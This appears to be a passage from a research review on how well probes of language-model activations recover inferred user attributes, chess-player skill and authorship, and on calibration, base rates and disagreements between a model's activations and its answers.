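A probe can score poorly because the text contains too little evidence, because the probe misses what the model has inferred, or because the model hasn't inferred much. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early study, shows all three. It probed RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are older and smaller than today's chatbots, for the age and gender of people who wrote reviews and social media posts. The probe was a small two-layer neural network, so it could also find non-linear patterns.

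For gender, the probe on RoBERTa-large had an average F1 of 81 on Facebook posts by public figures and 57 on posts by members of Congress. The model and the type of probe were the same, so the difference must come from the texts and their authors. Politicians' posts are more formal and may contain fewer clues about gender.

Probe results also depended on the model. Lauscher and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, and increasing the training text from one billion to about 30 billion words raised the F1 by 8.6 points on average. Further training on other tasks tended to overwrite information about age and gender in the last layers, so a probe that reads only those layers could fail even if earlier layers still held the information.

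Chatbots have replaced these models in most later research, and conversations have largely replaced reviews and posts. But *Topics as Proxies* does not separate the three causes as clearly. Kimi's poor guesses on the same conversations suggest that they contain little evidence of the attributes, as does the relatively good result for English proficiency, which can affect every sentence a person writes. However, Kimi answered with its thinking mode off, and the probes had to find a pattern in thousands of activations using data from only about 1,400 people in PRISM. The probes also read activations at the last token of the conversation, where a model may not yet have estimated an attribute that nobody has asked about.

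A text-only baseline like Garg's would help here too. If a word-count classifier did much better than the probes on PRISM, the words would contain evidence that the model had not encoded or the probes had missed.

### Topics as evidence

Word counts might predict user attributes fairly well because people's choice of topic is related to who they are. In PRISM, women were more likely to discuss recipes and travel, men to discuss AI, and older people to ask about the weather.

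The topic of a conversation also affects the models' answers more than the user's demographic group does. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the models' advice. When two users had discussed the same topic, the salaries Gemma recommended differed by an average of $1,494 if the users were in the same demographic group and $1,508 if they were not. When the users had discussed different topics, the averages were $1,678 and $1,681. Changing the topic added about $180 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $14.

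Topics can still create gaps between groups. A previous conversation about job search lowers the recommended salary, and younger people discuss job search more often, so they receive slightly lower recommendations even if the model never infers their age. But when the researchers included topic in their regressions, the small influence of the demographic attributes fell by only 14% on average.

### A test that scored the probabilities

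These results on conversations don't show whether the probabilities behind the labels are calibrated. A 2024 experiment tested this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using essays from the dating site OkCupid. The model read about 300 words by each author and chose between labels such as "male" and "female". The researchers scored its probabilities for those labels with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the categories, so its values for two categories are twice the usual ones.

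For gender, GPT-3.5 was right 86% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.27, far better than the 0.50 from predicting the base rate. For age, split at 30, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common group, but its Brier score of 0.53 was slightly worse than the base rate's 0.50. The age predictions were informative but overconfident. A forecaster who was right 66% of the time and always claimed 86% confidence would get the same score. Correcting the probabilities with isotonic regression lowered the age score to 0.31 and left the accuracy almost unchanged.

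The model inferred authors' sexual orientation correctly only 67% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right for 93% of them. This suggests that the model was not simply favoring the majority.

Dating profiles are an easy case because people write them to describe themselves. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six newer frontier models, also reports miscalibrated confidence about an author's age. PRISM and the donated ChatGPT histories are more realistic than dating profiles, but the tests on them scored only the model's chosen label.

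The probes trained on PRISM already produce a probability for every conversation, and the survey provides the users' true attributes. One could select the conversations that reveal least about the user, group them by topic, and plot the probes' probabilities against the actual share of men or of people over 55 in each group. This would need the unbalanced probes, since balancing removes the base rates.

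## Inferring a chess player's skill, where the true answer is known

Surveys supplied true answers for about 1,400 people in PRISM. Chess supplies them for millions of games, because the website Lichess publishes its games together with both players' ratings. A rating predicts results. On the widely used Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

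counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Skill is also a number, so the right default reading is an average rating and not the share of people in some category.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPTs on 16 million Lichess games. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. The models were trained only to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which don't include the players' ratings. The larger model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of about 1,300. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their skill improves the predictions.

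### A probe for strong and weak players

Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the 16-layer model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best probe on a network of the same design with random weights. For the 8-layer model, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

The random network is a useful control because its activations still depend on the characters in the transcript, so a probe can learn some surface patterns from them. By Garg's measure, the trained 16-layer model closes 69% of the gap between this control and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues' gender probe closes only about a quarter, but the two figures use different baselines. A classifier that counted moves and pairs of moves might well beat a random network.

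The probes read activations between turns 25 and 35 because Karvonen expected skill to be hard to predict early in a game. Players of very different strength can open with the same memorised moves.

### Why a narrow range of skill flatters weak methods

Karvonen first tried to predict the rating itself. The probe was off by 150 points on average, while a probe on a random network was off by only 215. A low error was easy to get because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, and guessing 1700 for all of those players would never be off by more than 200 points.

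According to *chess_llm_interpretability*, Karvonen's published code, the classification test uses the lowest and highest of six equally large groups, so about a sixth of the players were rated below 1550 and a sixth above 2050. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 258 points, and always guessing the average gives a mean error of about 206. The random network's error of 215 is no better than that. The trained model's error of 150 is about 27% lower than the 206 from guessing the average, which corresponds to explaining 47% of the variance in ratings.

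Under the same assumptions, a probe that explains 47% of the variance should put about 90.5% of the players in the two outer groups on the right side of the average, as Karvonen found, but only about 74% of all players. Much of the high accuracy therefore comes from leaving out the middle two-thirds of players. This calculation is rough, and it fits the random network less well. For that network, an accuracy of 69.3% would imply an error of about 195 points instead of 215.

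Errors from different populations are hard to compare for the same reason. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (Omori and Tadepalli, 2024) estimated ratings from 1.2 million Lichess games with a network that is not a language model. Without clock times, the network's average error was 239 points, much larger than 150, but ratings in that sample also varied more. Always guessing the mean gave an average error of 346 points. The network reduced that error by 31%, slightly more than the reduction estimated above for Karvonen's probe. Adding the time left on the players' clocks lowered the network's error to 182 points.

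### The reading before the first move

Before anyone has moved, a probe can only give every player the same number c. Its average squared error is then

variance of the ratings + (average rating − c)²,

which is smallest when c is the average rating of the population. (If the probe minimises the absolute error instead, the best choice is the median.)

The average rating depends on which games are counted. It is 1,690 in Karvonen's training data and 1,514 in Omori and Tadepalli's sample from the same website, so a default of 1,690 would be 176 points too high for the second. Both figures are averages over games, so people who play a lot count for more. The probe's training data differ from both, because Karvonen's code discards games that are too short, which leaves less than half of them. If weak players' games tend to end sooner, the average rating is higher in the remaining games than in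 all games.

Over a fixed set of games, a calibrated probe's average reading should also stay at the population's average at every turn, while its individual readings spread out as evidence comes in. If the probe explains 47% of the variance in ratings by turn 25, its readings should have a standard deviation of about 177 points, compared with 258 for the ratings. A wider spread would mean that the probe is overconfident.

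A calibrated probe will therefore underestimate most very strong players and overestimate most very weak ones. Omori and Tadepalli give an extreme example, a fast game in which their network estimated ratings of 1459 and 1460 for players rated 2922 and 3163. Those estimates are close to the average of 1514, so the network detected no unusual strength in that game.

A numerical reading also has an ambiguity that a gender reading lacks. An estimate of 1,690 can result from no evidence or from 30 turns of thoroughly average play. The two-class probe has a similar problem, because 0.5 is both the right default for two groups of about equal size and a sensible reading for a player known to be average. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, such as "1,690, give or take 258".

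Nobody seems to have tested the default. Karvonen's published readings come from later in the game. Omori and Tadepalli's network outputs a rating after every move, but they do not report how the error changes from the first move to the last. They also describe part of the network as bidirectional, which usually means its early outputs also depend on later moves.

The test would be easy to run on Karvonen's models, because every transcript starts with a semicolon. The activations at that character are identical in all games, so a probe trained there could learn only the average. Training a regression probe on later turns and applying it to the semicolon would be more informative. A reading near the average would suggest that the model's estimate of skill starts at the base rate. A reading of 2,100 would be harder to interpret, since the probe would be extrapolating, as gender probes do on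 neutral questions.

### Games that begin with twenty random moves

Karvonen also had the models play Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the larger model's score dropped from 69.6% to 16.7%. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post on the same experiments, Karvonen suggests that the model had inferred that the players were weak. People whose games start with 20 random moves are probably not good at chess, so an accurate predictor should continue with weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe labelled 99.4% of 4,000 such games "low skill".

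Karvonen tested the idea further by steering the model with a skill vector, which is the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak ones. Each condition in the table covers 5,000 games by the 16-layer model. The last column converts the score into a rating difference using the formula at the start of this section.

| Starting position | Steering | Score | Rating relative to Stockfish |
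|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 69.6% | +144 |
| Normal | skill added | 72.3% | +167 |
| Normal | skill subtracted | 11.9% | −348 |
| After 20 random moves | none | 16.7% | −279 |
| After 20 random moves | skill added | 43.2% | −48 |
| After 20 random moves | skill subtracted | 5.9% | −481 |

The random moves lowered the model's performance by 423 points, and adding the skill vector recovered 231 of them. A vector taken from the probe's weights worked almost as well, with a score of 42.2%. From the normal position, adding the skill vector gained only 23 points. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training games, rated 1,690, is better than the model, so the model is already playing about as well as it can when it predicts typical players' moves.

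The apparent collapse at 99.4% is an error only if many of the people who play such openings are strong. One could settle this by finding the real games in the Lichess database with the least probable openings and looking up the players' ratings. It would also help to know how the probe labels games between the same two opponents from the normal starting position. Stockfish's lowest level plays at a rating of about 1,300, and the model is not much stronger, so the probe might label most of those games "low skill" too.

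If Stockfish plays at 1,300, the unsteered model plays at about 1,020 after the random moves, far below the 1,550 cutoff for the probe's weak class. This comparison is approximate because Lichess and Stockfish ratings use different scales. A two-class probe cannot show whether the model expected players rated 1,500 or 1,000. The regression probe could, though its training data included few players at the lower end.

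### Other explanations for the weak play

The positions themselves do not favour Stockfish, because random moves should help each side about equally often. That would pull the score towards 50% rather than far below it.

A model may simply play badly in positions unlike those it was trained on. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess model trained on an engine's evaluations, so it had no weak players to imitate. Its Lichess rating was 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting squares of the pieces. The evidence is mixed, though, because the model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reached 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Karvonen acknowledges that poor generalisation may explain the half of the lost performance that steering did not restore.

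It could also explain some of the restored half. Games by strong and weak players differ in many ways, and the skill vector contains all the average differences between them. Adding it may have made the activations more like those from orderly games, in which the model plays better regardless of what it has inferred about the players. The vector would then help a lot after random moves and very little from the normal position, as Karvonen observed.

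Comparing the skill vector with other meaningful directions would help to rule this out. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, shows why. It describes a direction that represents pins in another chess model. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing its king. Shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the model's evaluations, but a shift of the same strength along a placebo direction changed them more. The placebo direction represented any alignment between a king and a rook, bishop or queen, and was nearly at right angles to the pin direction.

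### A model that receives the rating as an input

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows how assuming a weak player can affect Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves. Maia-2 is given each player's skill level rather than inferring it. Its input is the position and a rating category for each player, one of 11 ranging from below 1100 to 2000 or above. Someone always has to choose a category, so the model has no default assumption about an unknown player's skill.

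Jiao and colleagues selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces or a particular piece lacks enough defenders. None of the probes was trained to detect skill. Their average accuracy was about 96%, and it hardly changed with the rating. Even probes trained at the highest rating and applied at the lowest were still about 93% accurate.

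So Maia-2 represents the threat on the board even when it predicts that a weak player will overlook it. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, and made a separate version for each of 71 kinds of threat. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating, the share at the lowest rating was still 80.0%. The internal state therefore already contained the information needed for a better move.

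These results make Karvonen's explanation more plausible, since they show that the rating a chess model assumes can make it play far below its ability. But they cannot show that Karvonen's models assumed a low rating. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions that Maia-2 handles well at high ratings, whereas a model may never have learned to handle positions reached by random moves.

Karvonen's probes for the piece on each square, which are 99.6% accurate in normal games, would help explain the weak play after 20 random moves. If the probes stay accurate in those games, the model still represents the board correctly, and an inferred lack of skill becomes a better explanation. If their accuracy drops sharply, unfamiliar positions probably account for much of the weak play.

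Maia-2 could also provide a reference for skill probes. Because it gives the probability of a move at each rating, one can apply Bayes' rule to a whole game:

P(rating | moves) ∝ P(rating) × P(move 1 | position 1, rating) × P(move 2 | position 2, rating) × …

Before the first move, the estimate is P(rating), the base rate of each rating category. Each move then shifts the estimate by a known amount. The result is approximate because it treats a player's moves as independent given the rating and position. But it would show roughly how confident a probe should be at turn 5 or turn 25 of a single game, which the recorded rating alone cannot show.

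### When the exact estimate is known

In artificial data one can calculate the right estimate exactly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each state and update it by

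new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries in old belief × T),

where T is the matrix for the observed token. It contains the probabilities of emitting that token and moving from each state to each other state. Before the first token, the right belief is the share of time that the process spends in each state.

The first process has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. It spends a third of its time in each state, so the belief starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). With the published matrices, an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The first state stays at 0.36 because the earlier A still counts as evidence for it.

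Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to these exact beliefs. Plotted for all possible sequences, the beliefs form an intricate fractal, which the regression recovered from the last layer of the residual stream. It worked almost as well when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every sequence at the centre of the plot, with a probability of one third for each state. This was the correct result, since the activations contained no information about the shuffled beliefs.

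A second process has five states and spends a third of its time in one state and a sixth in each of the others. For this process, the researchers could recover the beliefs only from all layers together, not from any single layer. Two beliefs can imply the same next token but different later ones, and a transformer can drop the difference between them before its output. For the three-state process, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the final layer's output matched the exact beliefs, but the activations just after attention, the step that gathers information from earlier tokens, had a markedly different geometry. A probe that reads a single point in the network can therefore miss an estimate that the model computes.

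Shai and colleagues briefly extend the idea to people. They suggest that each user in the training data is like a separate process, and that a model must infer the user from the text. If so, its estimate of the user should start at the mix of users in its training data and move towards the actual user at a predictable rate. They did not test this.

The experiments show that training on prediction alone can produce nearly exact graded estimates, which a linear readout can recover. They do not show that a chatbot estimates a user's gender or age equally well. The artificial processes have three to five states and two or three tokens, and the researchers trained and tested each transformer on the same process, with enormous amounts of training data. Human language has far more hidden states than a model has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect a language model's estimates to be compressed.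 An attribute that barely affects the next words may be lost in the compression. Further training can also move a chatbot's estimates away from the mix of authors in its original training text.

A probe's functional form can also introduce error. Shai and colleagues recovered probabilities as a linear function of the activations, while most attribute probes assume that the log-odds are linear. Probabilities and log-odds cannot both be exactly linear in the activations over the whole range. If a language model represented a user's gender the way the transformers in that study represent hidden states, a logistic probe could give the wrong probability even where the model's estimate was exact.

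## When a model's answer and its activations disagree about a person

Even if a model's internal estimate is accurate, its answer may not be, because the model still has to turn its activations into words. If a chatbot calls nearly every unknown user a man, its activations may already lean male, in which case an accurate probe should also read "male". Or the skew may arise only when the chatbot answers, and then the probe and the answer can disagree.

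### Did a person or an AI write this?

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined such disagreements about whether an author is a person or an AI. The study uses 300 German chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Each collection includes human and AI texts on the same topics. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model can have seen them in training.

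Laubrock compared six open-weight base models, trained mostly to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which were trained further as assistants. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI wrote a text, recorded the log-odds of the two answer words, averaged over both orders of the options, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

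### Sensitivity and criterion

One number isn't enough to describe such answers. In an earlier pilot, Laubrock asked four commercial models about the chat messages, and none of them recognised more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini gave similar labels for different reasons. Claude's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

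Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates these problems. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. It is the same quantity as the separation s in Hai and Li's model of two bell-shaped clusters, and one can calculate it from the AUC:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.90 gives 1.8 and 0.20 gives −1.2. A negative d′ means that the scores rank the groups the wrong way round.

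The criterion, c, describes where the model draws the line between its two answers. If H is the share of AI texts that it calls AI, and F the share of human texts that it calls AI, then

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the model favors answering "human". For example, a model that calls 16% of AI texts and 2% of human texts "AI" has a c of about 1.5. Its d′ is about 1.1, so it can partly tell the groups apart even though it nearly always answers "human".

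Adding a constant to all the log-odds moves the criterion but doesn't change d′ or the AUC. A skewed default is therefore a problem with the criterion.

### Answers that rank texts the wrong way round

The table shows d′ for the probes, a classifier that counts words, and the models' own answers. The answer columns give the range across the six models, using the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Word counts | Probes, median | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
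|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | near the maximum | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | near the maximum | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated human from AI texts far better than the answers did. But word counts did about as well as the probes or better, as in Garg's re-test of the role-played conversations, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode anything special about authorship.

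Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in d′ across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that started at chance, a drop of this size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The effect varied with the wording, and sensitivity fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

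Most models also collapsed to one label, giving the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. Which label a model favored could depend on the question. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order of the options and none of them with the other. Testing only one order would have shown a strong default but revealed little about how the model represents the texts.

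In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) attribute most of the gap between probes and answers to such badly placed thresholds. In their smallest model, the written answers scored 0.500, the log-odds behind the answers 0.887 and a probe 0.964, so reading the log-odds instead of the words closed 83% of the gap. But a threshold can't explain a negative d′, because moving it doesn't change how the texts are ranked. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversed ranking in a larger model, whose AUC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options when it had to answer with arbitrary letters.

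A reversed order can arise without the model misreading its own activations. Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, where their median d′ was about −0.5 in the Gemma models. Features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat, so a fixed rule that works for one can fail for the other.

A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI-written. The fine-tuned model's answers had a d′ of 4.28 on new texts from the same news collection and 2.18 on the newspaper segments, but −0.58 on the chat messages. Probes trained on the chat messages reached 1.32, close to the 1.42 before fine-tuning. The activations still separated the messages, but the model had learned an answering rule that worked for news.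 A gender probe trained on role-played users could fail on real users in the same way, ranking them in the wrong order as well as defaulting to the wrong answer.

### The same text with a different answer

To find where post-training changes the answer, Laubrock copied activations between a base model and its version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. The clearest results come from layer 16 of 32 in the Swiss open model Apertus. On textbook summaries, the base model's answers had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model's had −0.04. Copying the base model's activations for the summary into the fine-tuned model left d′ near chance, at −0.11, but copying those for the question and the words after it raised d′ to 0.41.

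By the middle of the network, the difference was in the tokens after the text. In earlier layers of Apertus, the text's own activations also contributed to the difference, so post-training changed the representation of the text at least slightly.

Probes on the text's tokens transferred between base and post-trained models almost without loss, but probes at the last token of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ on average in the upper third of the layers. Chen and colleagues' reading probes also use the end of a prompt, after an unfinished sentence about the user, so such probes may need retraining for each version of a model.

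Post-training can also make answers more accurate. Laubrock tested statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", for which probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. The Apertus base model's answers were worse than chance (d′ = −0.88) but became perfect after fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for Apertus and OLMo 2 found thousands of true-or-false tasks, but no requests to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This is consistent with the idea that answers improve when the training data include valid examples of the judgment, although a search for matching phrases can miss some examples.

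### Telling a model the base rate

Laubrock also tested whether the models use a base rate when they are given one. An added sentence said that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Since the base rate simply adds to the log-odds, going from 20% to 80% should shift every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77.

When a text's wording favors a human author by 2 to 1, the best answer still depends on what share of the texts are by an AI. If 20% are, the prior odds of an AI author are 1 to 4 and the final odds are 1 to 8, a probability of 0.11, so the best answer is "human". If 80% are, the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the final odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, so the best answer is "AI".

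The table shows how far the models' log-odds actually shifted, averaged over the three collections and both orders of the options.

| Model | Base: shift | Base: share of ideal | Post-trained: shift | Post-trained: share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 6% | 10.65 | 384% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 18% | 10.93 | 394% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 15% | 6.25 | 226% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 36% | 5.39 | 194% |
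| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 51% | 3.67 | 132% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 42% | 1.21 | 44% |

All the base models shifted too little, and five of the six post-trained models shifted too much. If the text in the example started at the correct 0.11, the Gemma 3 4B base model's shift would raise that value only to 0.13, while the post-trained version's shift would raise it above 0.999.

The wording of the sentence also mattered. Naming the human share before the AI share reduced the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61. Laubrock repeated the test with this wording in three model families, and in each the base and post-trained models stayed on the same side of the ideal.

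Some of the overreaction reflects the post-trained models' more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89 in these models, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models. Dividing all the log-odds by a constant would correct a uniform increase in scale, but not differences between texts in how far the base rate shifts them. A base rate should shift every text's log-odds equally, yet in most post-trained models the shift varied a lot, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14. Laubrock speculates that these models treat the sentence stating the base rate partly as a hint about the expected answer.

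Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the criterion did not move because the model was already giving almost every text the same answer. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

Telling a chatbot who its users are might therefore not give it a sensible default. Suppose a chatbot gives a 0.50 probability that an unknown user is male when told that half of its users are men. When told that 60% are men, it should answer 0.60. If it overreacted as strongly as the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it would answer 0.83, and if it underreacted as much as the base model, it would answer 0.51. Laubrock did not test gender, so the size of the error could be different.

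### Pictures of workers whose gender is not visible

In a study of images by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, answers and activations lean in opposite directions about the people depicted. Those people are neither authors nor users, so the study can show that such a disagreement is possible, but not what a chatbot assumes about the person typing.

Their measure of the activations, the Latent Association Leaning Score, doesn't require training a probe. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and computes activations for each. The researchers projected each patch's activations into the space where the model represents words, then found the 20 nearest words from a list with equal numbers of male and female words, such as "father" and "mother". A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbors scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest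 scores.

The score measures nearness to a word, not probability, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 70% probability that the worker is a woman. Researchers can compare the scores of different pictures, but they can't check the scores' calibration against the share of women in a job.

When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender. When asked to guess "male or female", all four called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and at least 98% of the waiters male, although 92% of hairdressers and 70% of waiters in the US are women. Makeup artist was the only job that all four mostly labelled female. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the activations leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean shrank sharply towards the output.

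The gender lean in the activations affects the answers. In Qwen2-VL, removing a single gender direction from the image activations at layer 16 lowered the share of nurses labelled female from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female answers for three jobs from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size hardly changed the share.

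Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress the female signal. Laubrock's experiments suggest another possibility. The score measures the activations of image patches, but the answer forms at the last token, which can take in information from the patches in earlier layers. If it does, later changes to the patch activations would have little effect on the answer. The model might instead have a skewed criterion and require a lot of evidence before it answers "female".

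The base version of Qwen2-VL showed a milder form of the same pattern, so post-training did not create it. When the researchers gave the post-trained model only the name of a job and no picture, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger in layers closer to the output. The image result is therefore a poor guide to text-only models.

### Direct questions and generated stories

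Two answers from the same model can also disagree. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared eight models with a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In what they call explicit questioning, they asked who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. In implicit questioning, they asked for a film, podcast or other piece of media about a person in that role and recorded the main character's gender. (These terms describe the question, not the cues in a user's message.)

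The models' direct answers largely matched the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The generated media skewed further towards men, by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female). For the general-purpose models, this corresponds to a rise in the male share from 44% to 66%, though the 44% depends on how one converts answers such as "most often men" into percentages.

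Generated media could exaggerate a gender majority even if the model's underlying estimate didn't change. A direct question can get a graded answer, but a story needs a character of a particular gender. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which favors likely words. If the gender depended on a single word with a 0.60 probability of being male, this temperature would raise that probability to 0.79. But it would also make a female majority larger, so low-temperature sampling can't explain why the male share for cooks rose from 16% in direct answers to 79% in the generated media.

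The shift was small and not statistically significant for India, Kenya and Nigeria when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. When asked for balanced representation, models often overcorrected. With GPT-5.1, the request changed the correlation with the survey from 0.45 to −0.22.

Stories don't always skew male, since the characters in Choi and colleagues' requests were mostly female. So a model doesn't have a single answer about gender that a probe should match. Kazemi and colleagues also did not examine activations, so their results cannot show which kind of answer is closer to the model's internal estimate.

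### Demographic information that a model barely uses

Activations may also contain information that has almost no effect on the answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested this in Mistral-7B with prompts that describe a survey respondent by two attributes, such as age group and political party. Pew Research Center surveys provide real answers from the groups that the 169 combinations describe. The respondents in the prompts are personas, not users of the model.

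Robbani measured how much each pair of groups differs in its survey answers and how much the model's activations for the two groups differ, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Some attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, matched the survey well, with a correlation as high as 0.63 after correction for picking the best of 1,024 heads. One head had a significant correlation for all six pairs of attributes tested, though correlations were generally weaker for pairs that included race.

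The answers hardly reflected this structure. Replacing the respondent's whole identity moved the predicted answers towards the new group's real ones by about 0.004 on average, compared with a total error of about 0.37. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's prediction changed by only 1.7. Robbani measured the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions, so identity might matter more in free text, as it did when Chen and colleagues steered a chatbot's recommendations.

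A close match between the activations and the survey also did not mean that the model used the information. Robbani copied the activations of all the heads in layer 11 from one group's prompt to another's. This had a clear effect only for race combined with political ideology, where the match with the survey was among the weakest. Education combined with income had one of the best matches but no clear effect. The test used only 12 pairs of groups for each combination. It also changed one layer at a time, so it could have missed information that the model stores in several layers.

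A probe on the best general head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did. This doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge about the groups, because the probe had mainly learned how people in general answer a question. A simple baseline, which predicted the average of the other groups' answers to the same question, did better than the probe. For age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe and about 0.30 for the model. When Robbani ranked the groups within each question, neither the probe nor the model's answers came close to the real order.

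### Inferences these results block

In *What gives you away*, the model's "male" answers can't confirm the probe's male reading, because the model's criterion for answering "male" and the probe's intercept can be skewed independently. For the same reason, Kimi's frequent "male" guesses about real users don't show that its activations lean male. A readout trained on a model's stated beliefs can also inherit a skew caused by the question.

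Inferring a model's answer from its activations is no safer. A probe may correctly read a 0.50 probability that the user is male in a model that answers "male" every time, or accurately read a user's age group in a model whose advice doesn't depend on age. If a probe predicts users' gender better than the model's answers do, that is evidence of unused knowledge only if the probe also beats a classifier that uses the text alone and a guess of the more common gender every time.

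A researcher can run a cleaner test by putting a neutral message first and then adding a sentence about the share of men among the users. The message's activations don't depend on later tokens, so a probe on them will give exactly the same reading whether the stated share is 20% or 80%. Any change in the model's answer must then come from the later tokens, and comparing that change with the ideal shift of 2.77 would show how well the model uses the base rate.
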